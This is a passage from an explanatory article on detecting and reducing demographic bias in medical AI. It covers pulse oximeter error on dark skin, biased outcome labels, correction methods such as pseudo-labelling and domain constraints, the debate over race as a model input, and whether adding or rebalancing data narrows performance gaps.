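Without figures for each group, a high overall score says little about a small group. Let S be a model's overall sensitivity and x the group's share of the ill patients in the test. Even if the model finds every case outside the group, its sensitivity within the group could be as low as

1 − (1 − S)/x.

If a group makes up 14% of the ill patients, a model with an overall sensitivity of 90% could detect as few as 29% of the ill patients in that group. If its overall sensitivity is 86% or lower, it could miss all of them. These are worst cases and real gaps are usually much smaller, but the overall figure alone can't rule them out.

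Reporting results by group helps only if each group is large enough. Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients a study would need to measure a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity to within five percentage points for men and women separately. At a sensitivity of about 90%, it would need 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If a tenth of patients have the disease, the study would need about 2,800 patients in total, but the one they used as an example had 1,232.

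### How a pulse oximeter works

Patients who are in the dataset can also be measured inaccurately. A well-studied example is the pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a fingertip that estimates oxygen saturation. This is the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. The reference standard is a blood sample from an artery. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* notes that taking this sample is often painful and captures only a single moment, so hospitals rely on oximeters for continuous monitoring.

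The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through has a pulsing part (AC) and a steady part (DC). The device calculates the ratio

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

and converts R into a saturation using a formula based on earlier measurements in volunteers.

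Skin colour affects oximeter readings because the light sources in commercial oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly. Darker skin therefore changes the mix of light that reaches the blood, and the formula no longer fits. If each source emitted only one wavelength, melanin would absorb the same fraction of the AC and DC light, and its effect would cancel out.

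Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) argue in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that single-wavelength light sources could largely eliminate this bias. They base this on a mathematical model that uses published error rates, so the idea still needs testing in patients.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

Concern about the devices grew in 2020, when researchers compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88%, which is dangerously low, when the oximeter read 92% to 96%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

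Race is a crude stand-in for skin colour. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) instead measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, in 903 intensive care patients in England. The study tested five models of oximeter that the National Health Service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

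That sounds trivial, but the home scheme told patients to seek help only if their reading was 94% or lower. The team calculated how often the reading was above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or less. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. (The 2020 percentages aren't comparable, because they describe how many reassuring readings were wrong, not how many cases of low oxygen the device missed.)

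The devices did give fewer false alarms for patients with dark skin. They also tended to read too low when saturation was high, so the extra point or so on dark skin sometimes made the reading more accurate. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the bias, so the error might be smaller in people at home.

### Why the standard test misses the problem

The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy combines its average error (its bias) with the scatter of its readings:

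root-mean-square error = √(bias² + scatter²).

Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that when true saturation is 92% they average 91.25% in light skin and 92.75% in dark skin. The root-mean-square error is 3.1 points for both groups, because the formula squares the bias and so treats readings that are too high the same as readings that are too low. But if the readings follow a bell curve, 18% of those from light skin and 34% of those from dark skin will be above 94%.

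Martin and colleagues also found that this measure showed no clear pattern by skin tone. They point out that the current international standard relies on this measure alone, requires only ten test subjects, and sets no requirement for skin tone.

US rules have been slow to change. The FDA warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings, and it held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". According to Martin and colleagues, the draft recommends testing each device on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

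They consider the draft's limit on bias too loose. It would accept a 1.5-point difference across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one they compared. The differences they observed were at most 1.5 points, yet came with large gaps in missed cases.

FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters will replace guidance from 2013 once it is final, according to the agency's *Pulse Oximeters* page. The agency had not finalised the draft by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the agency will publish the final version if resources permit.

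### One wrong reading in both the input and the label

Oxygen saturation is a common input for models that warn of deterioration, and it can also define the outcome they predict. Suppose a model uses the noon reading to predict whether a patient will have low oxygen by 6 p.m., and the label counts a reading of 90% or less as low. The table shows two patients with the same true saturation, but one patient's oximeter reads two percentage points too high.

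| | Accurate oximeter | Oximeter reads too high |
|---|---|---|
| True saturation at noon | 92% | 92% |
| Noon reading (input) | 92% | 94% |
| True saturation at 6 p.m. | 89% | 89% |
| 6 p.m. reading | 89% | 91% |
| Label | Low oxygen | Not low |

The second patient looks healthier at noon and then appears to stay well. A low risk score for this patient will count as a correct prediction, even though the model missed a real emergency. If such errors are more common in patients with dark skin, the model will learn to underestimate their risk.

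Labels based on arterial blood tests would expose the error. But doctors order those tests for only some patients, and probably less often when the oximeter reading looks reassuring, so the patients with the most misleading readings may have no label.

The error can also affect labels by delaying treatment. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* cites research on adults hospitalised with COVID-19, in which clinicians took a median of one hour longer to recognise eligibility for treatment in Black patients than in White patients. A label based on when treatment began would include that delay.

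Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't remove the bias in oximeter readings. *Bias in vital signs?* describes models that predict patients' ethnicity from their heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The AUC was 0.72 when the saturation came from an oximeter and 0.60 when it came from an arterial line. The oximeter readings therefore seem to contain information about ethnicity that true oxygen levels do not.

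### When the race field is wrong

Any audit by race or ethnicity depends on that information being recorded correctly. Staff may ask the patient, guess or leave the field blank. Even in the English oximeter study, which deliberately recruited more people with dark skin, ethnicity was unavailable or not stated for 166 of the 903 patients.

Researchers sometimes guess demographic details that a study didn't report. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a review of AI tools already in clinical use, inferred race from the country of origin when it was missing. That method gives everyone from a country the same race, so it can't count the country's racial minorities.

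Random mistakes in recording patients' groups usually make a performance gap look smaller, especially when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases among 1,000 ill patients in Group A and 70% among 100 ill patients in Group B. If staff record 5% of each group as belonging to the other, the records for Group B will contain 95 of its own patients and 50 from Group A. Group B's measured sensitivity will rise to about 77%, while Group A's will stay close to 90%, so the gap will appear to be 13 points instead of 20.

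Broad categories cause a similar problem even when staff fill them in correctly. Suppose a model detects disease in 90% of 800 ill patients from one group and 50% of 200 from another. If all 1,000 are recorded as "Asian", the sensitivity for the category will be 82%. Very small groups are often combined under "other", where a serious failure in one group can go unnoticed.

The oximeter study shows how poorly recorded ethnicity can stand in for skin tone, which causes the error. The instrument that measured skin tone classed 455 patients' skin as brown or dark, but only 177 patients were recorded as Black. Even if all 177 of them and all 166 patients with no recorded ethnicity had brown or dark skin, so did at least 112 patients recorded as White, Asian, or mixed or other. An audit that compared only Black and White patients would leave out most of these 112 or count them in the group assumed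 to have light skin.

Measuring skin tone would make an audit of oximeters more accurate. It would help less in finding out whether doctors order fewer tests for some patients, because that may depend more on a patient's language, insurance or perceived race than on their exact skin tone.

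## Can biased labels be detected or corrected without new data?

An audit can miss label bias even when every patient's group is recorded correctly, because it compares the model's output with the labels. In the earlier example, two groups each had 100 infected patients, and doctors tested and recorded 80 of the infections in Group A and 60 in Group B. Suppose a model flags 64 of the recorded cases in Group A and 48 in Group B.

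| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 80 | 60 |
| Recorded cases the model finds | 64 | 48 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity if it finds no unrecorded case | 64% | 48% |
| True sensitivity if it finds every unrecorded case | 84% | 88% |

The model finds 80% of recorded cases in both groups, but when unrecorded cases are included, it could be much worse for Group B, or slightly better. The 80% figure is right for both groups if the model finds unrecorded cases as readily as recorded ones. That is unlikely if doctors failed to test people because their symptoms were unusual, since the model learned from patients with typical symptoms.

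A cleverer analysis of the same records can't solve this, because a hospital with correct labels could have identical records. For example, a second hospital might have only 80 infected people in Group A and 60 in Group B, and its doctors might find them all. Any audit that uses only the records would give the same result for both hospitals, even though only the first hospital's labels are biased. To detect label bias, an auditor needs some information from outside the label.

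### Second outcomes, chart reviews and random tests

The evidence of label bias that is easiest to obtain is a second outcome the hospital already records, such as the chronic conditions used to reveal bias in the cost-based algorithm. The strength of this evidence depends on how the second outcome relates to the target outcome. If the second outcome is a consequence of the illness, a difference in it between groups with equal scores can prove bias, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that bias is absent.

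Mhasawade and colleagues show that the logic reverses when the second outcome is a cause. Suppose high blood pressure stands in for stroke, and a patient's group and the model's inputs affect strokes only through blood pressure. If patients with equal scores have the same rate of high blood pressure in both groups, they must also have the same stroke risk. But a difference in those rates implies a difference in stroke risk only under further assumptions.

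Either way, the auditor has to assume that the second outcome has no group-related error of its own. Bills and diagnoses both depend on how often a patient sees a doctor, so checking one against the other can miss an error they share.

In a chart review, trained readers apply a definition of the disease to the full notes. Researchers used this method to find the sepsis cases that billing codes had missed. But a review can't find an infection that nobody suspected or described.

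Testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors left untested avoids that problem, but it requires some new data and can take many tests. In the example, doctors left 600 people untested in Group A, of whom 3.3% were infected, and 800 in Group B, of whom 5% were infected. Researchers would need to test about 2,250 untested people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

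### A tool that checks for misleading cues

Several research groups have built tools that search a dataset for bias before anyone trains a model on it. One such tool, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of a set of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic that use different cameras. Staff at the cancer clinic often place a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to treat the ruler and the camera as signs of cancer, and then fail on smartphone photographs.

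Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool gives two scores to each attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the type of camera. An attribute's utility is the amount of information it carries about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H measures uncertainty. Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input, such as an image or text. An attribute that scores high on both measures may be a shortcut, but someone with medical knowledge must decide whether it is a legitimate sign of disease.

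The team tried the tool on three kinds of data. In 25,331 skin photographs, the biggest risks were image height, image width and year of collection, which probably reveal the camera or clinic. In 5,201 excerpts from clinical notes, labelled for stigmatising language, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records from 34,386 patients, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value, such as a temperature reading, was missing.

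To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, the team planted an artificial marker in the data, trained a model, and then reversed the marker's link to the label in the test data. When the marker's utility matched the levels found in the skin photographs, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because real shortcuts are harder to detect than the planted marker and rarely reverse completely.

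G-AUDIT measures utility against the recorded label, so it doesn't check whether that label is right. In the example with recorded infection rates of 8% and 6%, knowing a patient's group would reduce uncertainty about the label by only about 0.3%, and the tool would probably rank the group as a minor risk. Even a higher utility would be ambiguous, because it could come from more illness in one group or from better recording. The utility of 0.000 for skin colour in the photographs likewise doesn't show that the diagnoses were equally accurate on light and dark skin. AEquity, the subject of Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*, can compare candidate labels, but only if someone supplies a second label.

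### Estimating the missing test results

Developers who suspect that doctors undertested one group can try to correct for it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method for cases where groups are tested at different rates and untested patients count as healthy, a problem called disparate censorship. The method adapts expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses.

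Let x be a patient's inputs, t whether they had a test, and ỹ the recorded label, which is 0 for anyone untested. The method first trains a model f on only the tested patients to predict illness from x. It also trains a second model on all patients to estimate t̂, each patient's chance of being tested given x and their group. Only the second model uses the patient's group.

The expectation step gives each patient a working label Q:

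Q = ỹ if the patient had a test, and Q = f(x) if not.

An untested patient with an estimated risk of 20% therefore gets a label of 0.2 instead of 0. The maximization step then refits f to make this total, summed over all patients, as small as possible:

L(Q, f(x)) + Q × L(ỹ, f(x) × t̂).

The usual penalty for predicting p when the label is q is L(q, p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). The first term keeps the predictions close to the working labels. The second compares the record with the predicted chance that the outcome would be recorded. For example, a patient with a 20% risk of infection and a 50% chance of being tested has a 10% chance of a recorded infection.

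For an untested patient, the second term lowers the estimated risk, and lowers it more when a test was likely. By itself, the term would lower a Q of 0.2 to about 0.17 for a patient who had a 90% chance of a test, but only to 0.19 for one who had a 30% chance. This counteracts the tendency of ordinary training to underestimate risk for patients whom doctors rarely test. The two steps repeat until the predictions settle.

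Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. In their main scenario, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to get a test. Across simulations that varied the relationship between inputs and illness, the median AUC was 0.787 with the new method and 0.657 with ordinary training that counted untested patients as healthy.

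Simply training on tested patients gave an even higher median AUC, 0.815. But its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method, so the new method's main benefit is reliability. The new method also had the smallest median "ROC gap" (0.030), which is the area between two groups' curves of sensitivity against false-alarm rate. A gap of 0 means the curves are identical.

The new method's advantage depends on how many patients doctors tested and which group they undertested. When doctors tested few patients, every method left large gaps, and when they tested many, training on tested patients was good enough. The new method was also no longer clearly better when the undertested group had less disease, which matches the earlier theory that this kind of undertesting damages rankings less.

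The team then used intensive care records from 5,301 Black and White patients to predict sepsis in the next eight hours. About 90% had a blood culture, so the team treated their records as correct and hid some of the labels to simulate biased testing. In the main scenario, the method's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels and 0.593 for the best of the other methods. Three of the other methods had smaller ROC gaps than the method's 0.105, though one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

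This is encouraging evidence that the method can recover much of what biased testing hides. It doesn't show that the method would produce a useful sepsis alarm, because the biased testing was simulated and even complete labels gave a poor AUC. The second term also counts every confirmed case again, which inflates the predicted risks. If every patient were tested, a true risk of 10% would come out at about 18%. Both of the team's measures miss this because they depend only on how the model ranks patients, so developers would have to recalibrate the model before using it with a fixed threshold.

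The central assumption is that the inputs contain everything relevant to a patient's risk, so among patients with the same record, those whom doctors tested must be no sicker than those they didn't. If doctors choose whom to test partly by something that isn't in the record, such as how ill a person looks, then f overestimates risk from the start and the expectation step copies the error into the working labels. The correction could then overestimate risk in the group that doctors were slowest to test, as in the "bias reversal" described earlier.

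### Adding medical knowledge about untested patients

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for what doctors see but don't record. Each patient has a risk score

r = X·β + Z,

where X is the recorded information, β is the weight on each part of it, and Z stands for everything unrecorded that affects both the illness and the doctor's decision, such as visible pain. The chance of illness rises with r. The chance of a test rises with

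αr + X·δ,

where α measures how strongly testing follows risk, and δ captures other influences on testing, such as screening rules or bias. A negative δ for a group means that doctors test its members less than others at the same risk.

However, many combinations of these values can fit the same records. In the running example, doctors tested 600 of 2,000 people and found 140 infections. The true infection rate could be anything from 7%, if no untested person is infected, to 77%, if every untested person is.

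Balachandar and colleagues narrow the range with two kinds of medical knowledge. One is the disease's prevalence, which public health agencies often estimate. If 10% of the population is infected, there are 200 cases, so 60 of the 1,400 untested people are infected. The other is a judgement that some feature affects testing only through its effect on risk. For example, doctors probably don't consider a patient's height when deciding whether to test for cancer. If taller people still get more tests, the model can assign them a higher risk.

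The team proves that fixing one unknown quantity never makes the estimates of the others less precise on average, and usually makes them more precise. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints also brought nearly all the estimates closer to the truth.

The team then applied the model to 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, using seven features to estimate their risk of breast cancer and whether they would have a mammogram in the next ten years. Women of this age don't usually get screened, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't show. The estimated risks predicted later diagnoses, and the testing pattern the model inferred matched known public health policies. Without the prevalence constraint, the results were less plausible. These checks are reassuring, but a later diagnosis also requires a test, so they are weaker evidence about women who never had one.

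Wrong medical knowledge leads to wrong corrections. If the true prevalence in the running example is 10% but the developer enters 12%, the model will estimate that 100 cases are missing instead of 60. If doctors do consider height, the model will attribute the effect of this habit to a difference in risk.

Another weakness of the prevalence constraint, which matters for fairness, is that it fixes the total number of missing cases but not how they divide between groups. The constraint gives the total of 60, but the split into 20 for Group A and 40 for Group B depends on the rest of the model. A separate prevalence for each group would help, unless it came from diagnoses with the same bias.

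### When leaving out an input helps

Both methods try to reconstruct the true outcome. A simpler option is to keep training on the proxy but remove inputs that mainly predict its error. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* explains when this works.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the input in question and X the other inputs. Removing Z is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error in predicting Y if, among patients with the same X, Z is positively related to one of Y and Y′ and negatively related to the other. Removing Z also helps if Z is unrelated to Y. This result assumes that Z has a straight-line effect in the model. A more general version drops that assumption and covers several inputs at once. In that version, removing the inputs helps if, among patients with the same X, the full model's predictions tend to move in the opposite direction to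 the true outcome.

Differences in access to care can produce opposite signs. Suppose two patients each cost $10,000 last year. The first gets all the care they need and the second gets 80% of what they need, so meeting the second patient's full need would have cost $12,500. Suppose average need is $8,000 and half of any need above that average persists into the next year.

| | Full access | 80% access |
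|---|---|---|
| Cost last year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Need last year | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| Need next year | $9,000 | $10,250 |
| Cost next year | $9,000 | $8,200 |

Among patients with the same past cost, those with better access to care tend to have higher future costs but less need. A model that predicts cost from past cost and access would therefore rank a patient with better access above a sicker patient with worse access. Without the access variable, the model would give both patients the same score, which is still wrong but less so.

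The paper tests the idea on data that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study of the cost-based algorithm. The records are artificial, made to resemble the originals while protecting patients' privacy. Two models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model picked more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. Dropping the other inputs required no new data, but the chronic conditions are themselves recorded diagnoses, so that measure of health may also be biased.

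Removing an input makes predictions worse if the input contains real information about the true outcome. In the paper's simulation of criminal reoffending, including the neighbourhood improved predictions when people arrested in heavily policed areas really were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Extra information also generally helps when the label's errors are independent noise.

Developers can calculate an input's relationship with the proxy from their data, but they usually have to assume its relationship with the true outcome. The paper suggests measuring the true outcome in a small sample, or testing the choice under a range of plausible assumptions. The sample seems much better where a hospital can afford it, because a wrong guess about the relationship's sign can cause the correction to introduce new errors.

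### Should race be an input?

Race is the most disputed input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of US specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that adjust for race.

The best-known case is an equation that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. It raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. An estimate of 18 would become about 21, above the usual US cut-off of 20 for starting to build up waiting time for a transplant. The adjustment delayed diagnosis and transplant eligibility.

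A coalition of Philadelphia health systems dropped race from its kidney test and from tools for lung function, childbirth and anaemia in pregnancy. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) credits the kidney work with 63 transplants in 2023. The change is still incomplete. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called for race-free kidney estimates in decisions about medication.

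There is also a serious argument for including race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* notes the concern that leaving it out could make predictions less accurate for everyone and especially disadvantage minority groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, add that race can help a model account for inputs that are less reliable in one group.

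Their example is family history of colorectal cancer. If a doctor never asked about it, or the patient didn't know, the record may show no family history, and a model that doesn't use race will lower the predicted risk equally for everyone. Such gaps are common. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the availability and completeness of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

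Zink and colleagues used data from a study of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%), although a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

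The team compared a model that ignored race with one that used it and could weight family history differently for each racial group. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration for both groups. It also changed who was in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, raising the proportion who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. It barely improved how well the model ranked participants by risk, as overall AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613.

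Unreported family history probably can't explain the whole pattern. Even if half of Black participants' family histories had gone unreported, those who did report one should still have had about 1.7 times the odds of cancer. Mistaken reports or differences in screening may also contribute, and the team accepts that other effects may be involved. The adjustment can improve predictions whatever the cause, but it might still be needed even with better record-keeping.

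The kidney equation applied a fixed race multiplier based on a doubtful theory about bodies, which moved Black patients further from treatment. The cancer model instead learned its race adjustment from data on who developed cancer, and it moved more Black participants towards screening. A rule that bans race from every tool would remove both adjustments.

The case for including race still depends on a sound label. The cancer study's label came from state cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, so it depends less on whether a doctor ordered a particular test than a recorded diabetes diagnosis does. If the label is biased, race helps the model predict the bias, as in the earlier model of diabetes diagnoses. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not improve predictions in that case. Developers therefore need to know whether the error is in the inputs or the label before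 deciding whether to include race, but they often can't determine this from the records alone.

### Patients whom nobody tests

If doctors never test anyone under 30 for a disease, the records will be the same whether none of these patients have it or all of them do. Any correction therefore has to rely on an assumption about these patients rather than on evidence.

In Chang and Wiens's method, these patients' chance of a test, t̂, is zero, so the second term of the formula disappears and their estimated risk is f's extrapolation from older patients. Balachandar and colleagues' model can use the disease's prevalence to limit the total number of missing cases, but the share it assigns to people under 30 depends on the assumed relationship between age and risk. If the disease takes a different form in the young, both methods can be badly wrong, and nothing in the data will show the error.

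Changing the inputs, whether by removing one or adding race, doesn't help either. Developers still train the model on the recorded labels, which are "no disease" for every patient under 30.

Testing a small number of these patients would provide more information about them than any of the corrections. If a hospital tested 300 of them at random with an accurate test and found no cases, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% had the disease.

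## When does adding or rebalancing data narrow the gaps?

Developers who want a model to work better for an underrepresented group usually add ordinary records or change the proportions of the records they already have. They rarely test extra people at random. Whether adding or rebalancing records helps depends on why the model makes more errors in that group.

### Variance, noise and learning curves

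Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Variance is error that comes from learning from one particular sample of patients, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the inputs don't contain enough information about the outcome. Better or additional measurements of each patient reduce it. "Bias" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, namely the error of a model that is too simple for the pattern in the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. A more flexible model reduces it.

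A learning curve describes how error falls as the number of patients n from a group rises. Chen and colleagues use the form

error = δ + α/n^β,

where δ is a floor made up of noise and bias, and the second term is mostly variance. Suppose the second term is 2/√n in two groups, but the floor is 10% in Group A and 15% in Group B, because hospitals measure something important less accurately in Group B.

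| | Group A | Group B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 patients in A, 400 in B | 12% | 25% | 13 |
| 10,000 patients in each | 12% | 17% | 5 |
| 10,000 in each, measured equally well | 12% | 12% | 0 |

The first extra patients help most. Going from 400 to 1,600 patients cuts Group B's error by 5 points, but adding another 1,200 cuts it by only about 1.2 points.

Adding or rebalancing data doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose 8% of Group B's labels are wrong in both the training and test data. An evaluation could show an error of 12%, but if those errors are all on correctly labeled patients, the real error is 20%, because the model also matches the wrong label for the other 8%. Chen and colleagues put historical bias in labels outside the scope of their paper.

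They tested their approach on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston, using a model that predicted who would die in hospital. Error fell in every ethnic group as the training data grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. The model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, rather than for White patients, who made up 70.8%. The gaps also varied by illness. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, which suggests where to look for more patients or better measurements. If a group's error has stopped falling as data is added, better measurements are more promising.

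The curve treats each group's data separately, but data from one group can also improve a model's predictions for another. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, errors rose because each model had fewer examples.

### Changing the balance of men and women

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on rebalancing medical images. The researchers trained models to detect 14 chest conditions on X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the total number of images and the number with each disease the same.

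Models trained on images from one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal numbers. Balancing the data did not seem to reduce performance for either sex, since models trained on equal numbers did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. A program extracted the labels from radiology reports, so the labels may contain the errors described earlier.

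Gaps between the sexes, some of them large, remained in chest X-ray models even with balanced training data, according to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024). *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) examined whether breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs, causes such gaps. *Slicing Through Bias* reports that the results counted against this explanation.

Comparing existing datasets can't show how much representation matters. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found that models had their lowest F1 scores for patients under 40, and that these scores were lowest in the dataset with the fewest young patients. The paper attributes this to underrepresentation. But young people have less chest disease, and F1 also falls when a disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

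In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used images from a public archive of skin lesions to build training sets with exact proportions by sex or age, then tested every model on balanced data. The gap between the sexes followed the training mix, but unevenly. The standard model did better on men when men made up 95% of the training data, but did equally well on both sexes when women made up 95%.

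Age was different, because the model did best on the youngest patients, those aged 50 or under, whatever the mix of training data. This was true even with the set weighted towards older people, where only about 117 of the 2,348 images came from the youngest group. Lesions may be harder to classify in older people. The experiment is weaker evidence that recruiting more older people wouldn't help, because the set weighted towards them was so much smaller than the balanced one that both contained about 820 images from patients over 80.

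Similarly, a brain-scan model in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* worked better for women, although Raumanns and colleagues describe its training data as balanced by sex.

### Predicting whether balance will matter

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and uses that list to make a prediction. If ill men and ill women have similar representations, and so do healthy men and healthy women, a rule learned from men will also work for women, so changing the proportions of men and women in the training data will make little difference. If the representations differ between the sexes, the network needs examples of both.

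To state this precisely, take patients with the same label and compare the share of each group whose representations fall in a given region. Let ε be the largest difference for any region. Alloula and colleagues prove that if two models use the same representations and differ only in their final layer, then for any group

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

ignoring the signs of the changes. When ε is small, no change in the training mix can help one group much unless it also changes overall accuracy.

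The team then retrained the final layers of several models on data with 11 different mixes. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the retraining images came from them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none of them. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy by two or three percentage points. Neither how scarce a group was in the original data nor how poorly the model initially performed on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

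These findings are compatible with Larrazabal and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Alloula and colleagues trained their models on a random mix of patients before changing the proportions, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues trained some of their models without any X-rays of women. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks, some effects were up to ten times as steep.

A hospital that adapts a large existing model may therefore gain more from data collected on varied equipment than from data with equal numbers of men and women. It still needs enough patients from each group to test the result. The calculation compares patients with the same recorded label, so a developer can't use it to find out whether the label itself is wrong.

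### When another hospital's records make a model worse

Adding another hospital's records is often the easiest way to find more patients from a small group. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the effects of doing so with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. They trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on images from that hospital and a second. They tested both models at both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: ill and healthy patients at each hospital.

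Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the team kept the total number of images constant, the figure fell in 51% of comparisons.

The likely cause is that the model uses the hospital an image came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In one hospital's collection, 6.8% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in another's. A model trained on both can improve its score by recognising the source hospital and predicting pneumonia more readily for the first. It then misses more of the ill patients at the second hospital and raises more false alarms at the first. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same rate of disease often helped, but not always.

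These groups were defined by hospital and illness rather than demographics, but the same shortcut could harm the people the extra data was meant to help. Suppose a developer adds data from a hospital that serves mostly Black patients, and its records understate how common a disease is because doctors there order fewer tests. The model could learn to assign a lower risk to any scan that looks like it came from that hospital.

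Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found similarly mixed results when predicting deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. To choose which hospitals' records to add, the team trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and treated the hospitals as more similar the less accurately the classifier could do this. At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Similarity in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer between hospitals.

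At the hospital where the AUC rose to 0.855, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups grew from 19.8 to 44.8 percentage points. At another hospital, the same strategy cut the difference from 32.9 points to 5.0. Each hospital's test set had only 400 patients, so these changes may be mostly due to chance, as the team suggests for the first hospital. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall AUC would have had no reason to check whether the difference between groups had grown.

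### How AEquity chooses between remedies

AEquity, the Mount Sinai tool mentioned earlier, is meant to show developers which remedy they need before they collect most of their data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*.

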